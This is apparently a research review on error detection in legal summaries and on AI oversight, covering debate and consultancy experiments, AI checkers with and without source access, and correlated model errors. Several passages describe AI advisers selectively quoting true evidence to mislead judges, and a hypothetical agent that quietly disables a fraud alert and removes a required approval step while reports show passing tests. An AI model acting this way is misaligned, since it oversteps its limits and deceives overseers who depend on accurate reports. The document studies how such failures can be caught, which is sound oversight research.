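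*The Case for Curation* (Mart, 2013) also measured error by the relevant cases a system failed to find. Mart matched headnotes from 90 important federal and state cases and followed each one through the publisher's digest and citator. West's digest, classified by human editors, gave better results than the Lexis digest, produced mostly by algorithms. Neither citator did well. According to Filevine, only a third of the cases appeared in both. Relevant cases missing from KeyCite made up 42 percent of Shepard's results, and relevant cases missing from Shepard's made up 31 percent of KeyCite's.

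These omissions are relative to the other publisher's list, and Mart's team decided what was relevant. Still, a lawyer who used one service would not have known that the other had more useful cases. Mart advised lawyers to use several sources, which roughly doubles the work and the subscription fees. She later compared the top ten results from six research services and found hardly any overlap, according to LawNext (2017). That test measures search rankings more than headnotes, and a service that ranks a good case eleventh has made only a small error.

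*Surprising Differences* (Hook and Mattson, 2017) compared the two publishers' headnotes for the Supreme Court's written opinions from its 2009 term. As the title suggests, the publishers treated the same opinions differently. Such differences are weak evidence of error, because two careful editors can choose different points from one opinion and state both correctly.

### AI drafts at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court

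Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, checked published *ementas* against the opinions, along with drafts by MARIA, an AI system that works from the court's leading opinion. He chose 17 decisions on the constitutionality of laws that the court published between August and December 2024. By then the CNJ had recommended its standard form, but the court had not yet launched MARIA, so people had written all the published *ementas*. Burgos obtained a MARIA draft for each opinion in a test environment and left it unrevised, although Brazilian rules require a person to review such drafts before the court uses them.

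He then rated the human and AI versions on ten criteria. The table gives the number of *ementas* he judged adequate, partly adequate and inadequate, in that order.

| Criterion | Human | MARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the case | 13 / 4 / 0 | 14 / 3 / 0 |
| Facts, questions and reasons | 11 / 5 / 1 | 12 / 3 / 2 |
| No invented facts or law | 17 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 / 1 |
| No invented statement of the rule | 16 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 5 / 5 |
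| Laws cited | 3 / 4 / 0 (10 had no list) | 7 / 9 / 1 |
| Cases cited | 4 / 4 / 2 (7 had no list) | 7 / 7 / 3 |
| Heading | 8 / 8 / 1 | 8 / 7 / 2 |
| Content in the right sections | 14 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 4 |
| Clarity and concision | 13 / 3 / 1 | 3 / 10 / 4 |
| Precise terms and style | 14 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| **Overall** | 9 / 5 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 12 |

The overall grades are harsh because a single "inadequate" on anything except the lists of laws and cases made the whole *ementa* inadequate, so a draft could fail for being long-winded. MARIA's developers had chosen to include too much because they thought a reviser could delete a paragraph more easily than write a missing one.

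Burgos concludes that MARIA was about as faithful to the opinions as the human writers, and the first three rows support that conclusion. The one factual invention was in a draft for an opinion that cited several precedents without dates. MARIA made up dates, including February 2016 for a case the court decided in October 2024.

But Burgos counts invented rules separately, and MARIA did much worse on that measure. The standard form has a place for a general rule, which MARIA usually filled even when the opinion had not stated one, and five of its rules were inadequate. In one case, the court had decided that substitute members of a state audit court lacked a certain voting right. MARIA wrote that the voting right of substitute members did not extend to "auditors". "Substitute member" and "auditor" are titles for the same office, so the draft implied that substitute members had the right the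 court had denied them.

A reader of headnotes would care more about a false rule than a false date. Across the first four rows, 8 of MARIA's 17 drafts have at least one "inadequate" rating, compared with 1 of the 17 published *ementas*. Burgos treats an unrequested rule partly as a suggestion that the reviser can reject. That is reasonable for a drafting tool, but the reviser would have to know the opinion well to see that the rule about auditors was wrong.

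In another draft, MARIA presented the judge's quotation from the federal government's lawyers as the court's own reasoning. Hurried lawyers make a similar mistake with old American case reports.

Burgos found that the human writers mostly erred by leaving things out, while MARIA mostly included too much. One writer reused the *ementa* of a related case and omitted a second question, about the repeal of a ban on private monopolies in essential public services. MARIA's summary covered both questions. Omissions are harder to notice than unnecessary material, which wastes the reader's time.

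Two of the 17 cases had identical opinions, but MARIA produced different drafts for them. One draft gave the reasons in five paragraphs and the other in eight, yet the longer draft omitted two important precedents that the shorter one listed. A system's score therefore depends partly on which draft the researcher gets.

Burgos did the rating alone, with the two versions labeled and side by side, and he adjusted his criteria as he went. He warns that 17 cases of one type cannot support general conclusions. One invention in 17 drafts is a rate of 6 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 29 percent.

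### Commercial research tools

The best-known test of commercial legal AI is *Hallucination-free?* (2025), by Magesh and colleagues. They asked more than 200 legal questions of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search a database of legal documents before answering. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), although vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues registered their plan before running the test, so they could not choose a convenient definition of hallucination afterwards.

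*Commit or Abstain?* compares this with a rate of at least 58 percent for general-purpose models. That figure comes from a different study with different questions, so the gap probably overstates how much the database search helped.

Researchers still rely on the lower figure. In August 2026, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* repeated it as about one query in six. It was measured on tools from 2024, so it is poor evidence about the products lawyers use now.

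The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* describes newer tests that split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the documents the tool retrieved. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 98 percent of a tool's claims are correct even though it gives a flawed answer to about 18 percent of questions, which is close to the lower end of what Magesh and colleagues found.

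A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave an example of these errors. If a lawyer asks the Westlaw or Lexis assistant whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, it might reply that the courts are split, cite a real case, and wrongly describe it as allowing the defence under certain conditions. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it fits the misdescribed cases that judges have found in AI-written briefs.

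Newer models have not always been better. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall steadily, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The Stanford researchers, however, found that the newest models almost never invent references. Both findings could be correct, because GPT-5.1 came out in 2025 and is no longer among the newest models. The rate for any model also depends heavily on the questions and on whether it can search a database.

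### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two people check the same material separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose two editors check a large collection of headnotes. Editor A finds 200 errors and editor B finds 180, and 120 of the errors are on both lists. B has found 120 of A's 200, or 60 percent. If B is just as good at finding the errors that A missed, then B's 180 are 60 percent of all the errors there are, and the total is 300:

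200 × 180 / 120 = 300

Together the editors have found 200 + 180 − 120 = 260 different errors, so about 40 remain.

The calculation assumes that the editors' chances of finding an error are independent, and in practice they rarely are. If the collection contained another 100 errors that neither editor could have noticed, perhaps because both had learned to treat a certain kind of exception as a minor detail, the true total would be 400 and 140 errors would remain undetected. The formula would still give 300, because the editors' lists and the overlap between them would be unchanged.

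Even if every error can be found, the estimate is too low when the same errors are hard for both editors to find. For example, there might be 200 easy errors, of which each editor finds 80 percent, and 200 hard ones, of which each finds 10 percent. Each editor will find about 180 errors, and about 130 will be on both lists. The formula gives a total of 249 errors, with 19 unseen, when 170 are actually unseen.

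The formula can also give too high a total. This happens if one editor is good at spotting false quotations and the other at spotting omissions, because they will share few findings. False alarms have the same effect, since the second editor is unlikely to repeat them.

Two AI models that check an agent's work may be far from independent. They may have been trained on much the same text and will probably receive the same instructions. If they are told to check whether refunds work, with no mention of fraud checks, both may overlook the alert that the agent switched off. They could still agree on nearly everything else, and the formula would then give an estimate of almost no unseen errors.

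Hellyer's study has the same limitation. A pair entered his sample only if at least one citator had labelled it negative, so he could not include negative treatments that all three had missed. His error rates are shares of the known negative treatments, and the true rates must be higher if any others exist. Suppose the sample held 300 negative pairs and Shepard's got 100 of them wrong. If all three citators had missed another 60, Shepard's would have been wrong about 160 out of 360, raising its error rate from 33 to 44 percent.

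The citators probably miss some of the same problems. A court can undermine an earlier decision without naming it, which leaves an editor with no obvious phrase to notice. Citators can also miss an explicit opinion. Kirschenfeld's sample included a 1994 decision, *Mulhall v. Advance Security*. Shepard's and KeyCite both listed the same later opinion as the most damaging, one that had criticised *Mulhall* and declined to follow it. A third service, Fastcase, used a simple program that searched opinions for standard phrases, and it found a judge noting that a federal appeals court had overruled *Mulhall* on another point in 2003. Kirschenfeld still scored Shepard's and KeyCite as correct because he was testing whether their labels fitted the opinion they had chosen.

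## Experiments with human reviewers who cannot read the source

Since 2022, researchers have been testing people who, unlike a lawyer who doubts a headnote, can't open the source or can look at it only briefly. In the usual design, two advisers read a short story, and a third person, called the judge, answers a question about it using only what the advisers write. The judge is in much the same position as a court that has both sides' briefs but no law library. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count every mistake, including those that nobody in the experiment noticed.

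### One round of a debate

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) developed the version closest to this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and gave the judge two possible answers to each question, one right and one wrong. Each adviser, or debater, had to defend one of the answers.

A question from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) can show how a round works. In the story, a spaceship run by a machine has trapped its passengers. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

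The judge first gives each answer a probability. She knows nothing about the story, so she will probably say 50 percent. The debaters then write their opening statements at the same time. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. These are highlighted in yellow, so the judge knows they are word for word from the story. The debater with the wrong answer might quote the machine as saying "My masters will be displeased with me" if the passengers arrive damaged, and argue that only bounty hunters would make such a demand. The judge sees neither statement until both are finished, because a debater who is lying often takes longer to write.

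The judge can now comment, ask questions and change her probabilities. She can also end the debate or ask for another round, in which the debaters answer each other. The debater with the right answer might then quote the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

When the judge stops, she receives a score:

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is her final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times she asked for another round. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50 percent without asking for another round gets −1. Her expected score is highest when she reports her actual confidence. Suppose she has an 80 percent chance of being right. If she reports 80 percent, her expected score before the penalty for extra rounds is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or −0.72. If she exaggerates and reports 95 percent, it falls to −0.92.

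Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant has twice as much space per round as each debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text in both settings, but in consultancy no opponent contradicts it.

### From no benefit to 88 percent

The earliest of these experiments found that arguments did not help people answer questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. On some questions the workers had only the story. On others they also had short quotes that writers had picked to support each answer, either alone or with the writers' arguments. Clicking on a quote took the worker to its place in the story, much as a pinpoint citation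 would.

On the largest group of questions, the workers were right 68 percent of the time with the story alone, 73 percent with the quotes, and 72 percent with the quotes and arguments. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter said they had come to distrust the arguments. Their distrust was reasonable, because the arguments' writers earned a bonus of 50 cents when a worker accepted a wrong answer and only 10 cents when a worker accepted a right one.

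Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither side answered the other. In their two-turn study, they added rebuttals, chose 16 of the better judges from a trial group, and allowed up to five minutes for each decision. The judges were right about 75 percent of the time without arguments and 72 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments still made no difference when the researchers changed the rewards so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75 percent sure.

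Michael and colleagues then tested judges who could not read the story themselves. Their 19 participants, including twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team, served as both advisers and judges. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40 percent of the time.

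Judges in consultancy scored worse than you would expect from their accuracy. They averaged −1.24, and would have scored higher by answering 50 percent at the start and stopping. They lost some points for extra rounds and more for confident wrong answers.

The difference between 84 and 74 percent only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. The researchers also added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, and some of the participants had changed by then. When GPT-4 acted as the adviser, accuracy was about the same in debate (78 percent) and consultancy (80 percent). GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

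Within months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had made AI advisers more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, GPT-4 Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one trained judges, who never saw the stories, were right 88 percent of the time in debate and 78 percent in consultancy. On a separate set of questions, judges who saw no arguments or quotes were right 60 percent of the time.

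| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single statements | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | 73% (quotes only) | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | 16 freelancers | Up to 5 minutes | 75% (quotes only) | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 19 students and researchers | None | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
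| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | The same group | None | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo advisers | 21 trained annotators | None | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not see the story. But Khan and colleagues stopped every debate after three rounds, and their judges did no better when they could ask questions than when they read a finished transcript. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason, since judges who could skim the story needed other people's arguments less. An engineer who can spend five minutes reading the agent's record may also gain much less from a debate than judges who could not see the story.

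### What a verified quote does and does not do

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

People do not always know what persuaded them, but other evidence also suggests that quotes help more than arguments. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, workers who said they read the quotes were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. AI judges that could not see the story also did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments.

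The software was very good at stopping fabrication. Khan and colleagues reviewed the judges' 161 mistakes and found that unverified quotes played a part in 3 percent of the mistaken consultancies and none of the mistaken debates. Selective quotation was a much bigger problem. In 74 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real lines that seemed to support its case and avoided the ones that disproved it. Judges often suspected this and asked for the missing evidence, but if none appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it didn't exist.

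Asking for more quotes does not solve this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story, compared with 3.5 percent in debates, yet judges made more mistakes with consultants than with debates. A large number of quotes may even mislead. Parrish and colleagues found that each extra quote attached to an answer made workers more likely to choose it, by about 3 percentage points when they saw no arguments and 4 when they did.

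It helped to have an opponent with a reason to quote the rest of the source. The line about the masters' displeasure is genuine, and a judge who saw only that line might well believe in the bounty hunters. The opposing debater wins by finding the line that explains what the masters want. Similarly, an agent could truthfully quote a log entry showing that every refund test passed. A second model rewarded for finding faults would have a reason to quote the entry showing that the agent switched off the fraud alert.

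The opponent still has to find the right passage in the source. In about two thirds of the debates in which Khan and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes, often when a decisive one was available. Michael and colleagues found a similar failure in 46 percent of the debates their judges got wrong, even though most of their debaters had competitive debating experience. Opposing lawyers in court can fail in the same way, as they did in *Noland* when they missed 21 fabricated quotations.

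Quotes also cannot prove that something is absent from a story. The best argument against the bounty hunters is that the story never mentions any. In a debate, the judge can reason that the other side would have quoted any mention of them, but in a consultancy she has only the consultant's word. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in about a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong. A reviewer has the same difficulty with a summary that says an agent changed nothing else.

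An accurate quote can also mislead because of the words around it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that, in oversight generally, the way an adviser frames truthful evidence affects how people interpret it, and requiring each report to be accurate does not control what else the exchange conveys. Software can confirm that the machine's line about its "masters" appears in the source, but the judge has to decide whether "masters" means the bounty hunters.

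### Judges with opinions of their own

A judge who has never heard of a story has no reason to prefer either answer, but a real reviewer often has a view before she starts. Two later studies tested people who already had a view.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, with help from GPT-4o advisers that could cite scientific sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63 to 70 percent. Accuracy was slightly lower after consultancy than before it, at 60 percent.

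The consultant did most harm when it contradicted people who were already right. In 76 sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a participant with mainstream views who had started with the correct one. Only 40 percent of these sessions ended with the participant still holding the correct answer. Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did among mainstream participants who began and ended with the wrong answer. Debate was less harmful in both respects, though participants were still overconfident after it. Its advantage over consultancy was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

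The largest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants. They judged claims about little-known subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, and neither side had a source text to quote. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after debate and fell from 51 to 49 percent after consultancy.

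This supports debate less strongly than it may seem to. The debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 members, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the final nine-point difference. Even after debate, participants were wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

The lack of quotes may be part of the reason. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debate judges who were at least 75 percent confident were right 94 percent of the time. In the new study, participants who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right only 75 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions, judges and advisers all differed. But Khan and colleagues had warned that their results depended on verified evidence, because without it a debater could make up a different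 story in which the wrong answer was true.

Both studies suggest that several judges are better than one. Khan and colleagues combined up to six judgments on the same debate, giving more weight to confident ones, and reached between 95 and 98 percent accuracy. Carro and colleagues reached 65 percent with a similar method. Letting participants discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. An organisation with several reviewers might therefore do better to collect their votes separately than to hold a meeting, but it would have to pay for several reviews of each item.

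### Reviewers who know the model is usually right

All the consultants described so far argued for the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, but a company would not use a model that was wrong so often. A reviewer normally knows that the model is right in most cases, so she has good reason to trust it even when she should not.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in two studies. They told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that it answered exactly three in four correctly. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with few speakers.

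In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, chatted with the model and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them read model-written arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Someone who always accepted the model's answers would have scored 75 percent.

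The model was wrong on one question for each participant, and in 72 of those 192 cases the participant answered correctly anyway. In 40 of the 72, the participant had noticed that the model's replies contradicted each other or had worked out the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model had changed its answer during the chat. But the overall results imply that participants also failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so they lost more by doubting it than they gained.

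Reading both arguments did help when the model was wrong. These cases matter most for oversight, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when most of the work she reviews is correct. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 repairs and 50 are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything makes 50 mistakes. A reviewer who stops 30 of the faulty repairs but also rejects 40 sound ones makes 60 mistakes, and most companies would still prefer her.

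Some evidence supports showing both sides even without a live exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used AI judges, found that debate was only slightly better than showing the judge separate cases for both answers. On hard questions, judge accuracy was 66 percent with debate and 62 percent with separate cases. Much of the benefit of debate may come from seeing the case for the other answer.

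The second study by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them look for evidence. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of points to investigate. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it were right 74 percent of the time. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points would help.

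Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group that could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims made participants more confident in its conclusion. A wrong answer about contract law may contain five true statements and one false one, and someone who checks the true ones first will feel reassured each time.

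The increase in confidence may still be rational. A person who searches for an error for 20 minutes and finds nothing has some reason to think there isn't one, especially if the model is usually right. Participants also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so their research helped somewhat. But they seem to have overestimated their chances of finding an error if there was one. A lawyer who checks three pinpoint citations, finds them accurate and trusts the rest of the brief is taking the same risk.

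Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the 106 people who had seen them, but two of the ten scored higher than all 106. Ten people are too few to prove much, and two others in the group did very badly. Still, the two high scores raise the possibility that a skilled reviewer does better if she forms her own view before reading the summary.

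Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. The hope was that they had learned to question the model and spot its mistakes. But on the general knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

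That approach works while people know things the model does not, so it becomes less useful as models learn more. The evidence for it is indirect, because people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions. It does not explain why people with a model also did better on questions about the QuALITY stories, but it is a simple alternative to the idea that they had become good at detecting the model's errors.

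In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who consulted a modern leading model that chose its own answer. The later study by Carro and colleagues doesn't provide one, since its consultant also had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate has done better than an adviser who is wrong half the time, but nobody yet knows whether it would improve on a model that is right 95 percent of the time.

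### How closely the experiments resemble professional review

The participants were mostly students, freelancers and online workers. An experienced engineer would know more about refund software than these people knew about Lojban, so she might notice when a summary sounded implausible. She would also have more to lose from a bad decision. But the participants expected frequent wrong answers, which probably kept them more alert than an engineer who rarely finds one.

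The stories are also much shorter than the records a reviewer may face. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, 3.5 percent of a story was about 1,000 characters. In an agent's record a hundred times as long, the same amount of quotation would cover 0.035 percent. This could still be enough if the dispute depended on a few lines, but the advisers would have to find those lines, and debaters failed at this fairly often even with stories of 5,000 words.

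Technical subjects may present a further difficulty. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates at OpenAI about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both sides knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently point to the faulty step. This was not a significant problem with the stories, where most disputes were about what a passage said. A dispute about whether a software repair will fail under heavy traffic may be more like the physics problems.

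In a debate, the more skilled side may also win with the worse case, as courts have long seen with lawyers. Michael and colleagues point out that AI debate can reduce this problem by using the same model on both sides. However, two equally skilled debaters may both fail to find the evidence.

The experiments also gave every judge a question and two answers, one of which was right, whereas the engineer reviewing the refund repair has to decide what to ask. A debate about whether refunds now work would probably miss the fraud alert. But if she asks whether there is any reason not to approve the repair, the model arguing against approval has a reason to search the whole record. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers would think to ask the broader question.

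## Experiments with AI checkers that can or cannot see the source

People in the debate and consultancy experiments often went wrong because nobody had shown them the passage they needed. A company could have a second model, which researchers usually call an AI judge or checker, compare the summary with the source and report any errors. But many checkers see only the user's request and the answer, so they are no better placed than an engineer who reads only the summary. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much difference seeing the source makes in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*.

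### An answer that looked careful

In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. The researchers showed a checker this reply three times without the passages, and it found nothing wrong each time. The reply was fluent and avoided guessing, as a good assistant should when it lacks information. When the researchers added the passages, the same checker flagged the reply because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and perhaps as much as $500.

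A more capable checker could not have found this error from the reply alone. It might have had information about what builders charge, but not about what the three passages said.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven public datasets in which people or programs had already identified the errors. They added or removed the source while keeping the model, instructions and scoring the same. In one test, three checkers decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a checker catches and the share of good claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 50 percent. The checkers scored between 56.5 and 58.7 percent without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 percent with it. The most expensive checker cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but checkers given the same access to the document differed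 by only about two points.

A second test used answers like the one about the house. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and combined the share of errors a checker found with the share of its complaints that were right. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three, scored 0.217 without the source, and the mid-tier Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with it, which is still poor. In answers that had no errors, checkers with the source flagged 25 to 57 percent of the text, and those without it flagged 73 to 80 percent.

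The house example is therefore slightly misleading, because an uninformed checker more often complains too much than too little. The source's effect on how many errors the checkers found depends on how Kumar and colleagues matched complaints to the marked errors. With a lenient method, the checkers found 65 percent of the errors without the source and 91 percent with it. With a strict method, they found 95 percent without it and 92 percent with it.

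Giving the checker the source did not always help much. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9 to 70.0 percent, apparently because the checker could not make good use of so much text. Giving a checker an agent's whole record may therefore add little too.

An uninformed checker might still be useful if its confidence fell when it lacked information. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cheap checker, JEV, that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, and they passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41 percent as much. But on ordinary prose with no reference text, every language model they tested had accuracy close to chance and was still confident. A company that sends only its checker's uncertain cases for a second check would miss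 these cases.

### A good summary in place of the source

Companies often have a correct answer or a well-written summary on file that is much shorter than the source. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a checker could use one in place of the source. The checker assessed 310 AI-written news summaries using the original article, a correct summary by a human writer, both, or neither.

| What the checker saw besides the AI summary | Correct sentences it wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
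|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 56.5% |
| The human summary | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article | 31% | 76.9% |
| The article and the human summary | 70% | 61.8% |

The checker did worse with the human summary than with the article, and adding the summary to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the checker compared the two short texts because that was easier. Two good summaries can include different facts, so a true sentence looks unsupported if the other summary omits that fact. A checker that compared West's headnotes with those from LexisNexis would have the same problem.

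A reference did help when each question had only one right answer. In that test, the checker scored 91.9 percent when given the correct answer and 85.2 percent when given the source material. "How many refund tests failed?" has only one right answer, unlike "Is this a fair summary of the repair?"

Summaries also work well enough for sorting documents. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) asked models whether documents were relevant to a search. GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as well with summaries as with the full text, though a smaller model was less stable. Two of the three collections consisted of short passages, so the summaries had little to leave out. The result still fits the librarians' advice to use headnotes only for finding cases.

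A checker can also have too much information. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that human-written summaries were more faithful than those of five recent models. They object to checks that use only the source, because human writers often add true background that such checks count as invention. Their objection is fair for news or science summaries, but a source-only check is the right one for a headnote. A checker that searched the historical record would find Chief Justice Waite's remark about corporations and might approve Davis's headnote in *Santa Clara*. A checker with only Harlan's opinion could see that the Court had not decided the question.

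### Acting on an uninformed checker's complaints

A false complaint wastes a reviewer's time, but it can do more damage if a model acts on it automatically. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 1,080 responses to instructions that set requirements a program can check, such as length or format. A checker that could not see the instructions listed each response's faults, and the model that had written the response revised it. The share of requirements met fell from 84 to 70 percent. When the model was told to revise without a list of faults, the share rose to 87 percent.

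The model fixed 90 requirements with the checker's reports and 98 without them, but it broke 331 with them and only 56 without. The checker had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the model broke the other 146 while editing something else. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the share of requirements met fell every round, from 85 percent to 68 percent.

A checker without the instructions will predictably give bad advice about following them, so Kumar and colleagues also tried showing the checker the user's request with only the formal requirements removed. The share still fell by 8 points. Many companies could easily make this mistake by keeping their requirements in a separate policy that the checker never receives. For example, if a policy requires a manager to approve refunds above $500, a checker that has not seen it might report the approval step as a needless delay,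 and the agent would remove it.

The other two tests give weaker support.

| After one round of revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| With an uninformed checker's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| With an informed checker's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| With a program's exact findings | 90% | 81% | 91% |

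On the questions, the uninformed report did about as much harm as asking for a revision. On arithmetic, asking for a revision did far more harm than the report, probably because the model had nothing new to consult and changed answers that were already right. The informed checker in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave little or no benefit. When Kumar and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, informed reports improved all three results and uninformed reports again made them worse.

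Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 numerical tests in advance and ran 81. They report that only 32 met the target, though 50 went in the predicted direction. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates. No person checked the automated scoring, and most of the tests used a single cheap checker. The finding that seeing the source helps is fairly well supported, since it appeared with all three checkers and did not depend on the disputed matching method, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

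### Different models, similar mistakes

A company that cannot easily give a checker the source might ask several models and see whether they agree. This method assumes that a model repeats facts consistently but invents something different each time, as *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains. If so, disagreement between two summaries would reveal an error, as it did between rival English law reports.

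Comparing a model's repeated answers misses errors that the model makes every time. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), disagreement between answers was good at revealing errors that varied, but little better than chance at revealing errors that stayed the same. This is partly true by definition, as the paper acknowledges. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly found that several detection methods measured a model's consistency more than its correctness.

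Using models from different companies might solve this. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes it, arguing that models with different training are less likely to share gaps in their knowledge or make the same guesses. But different models still often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

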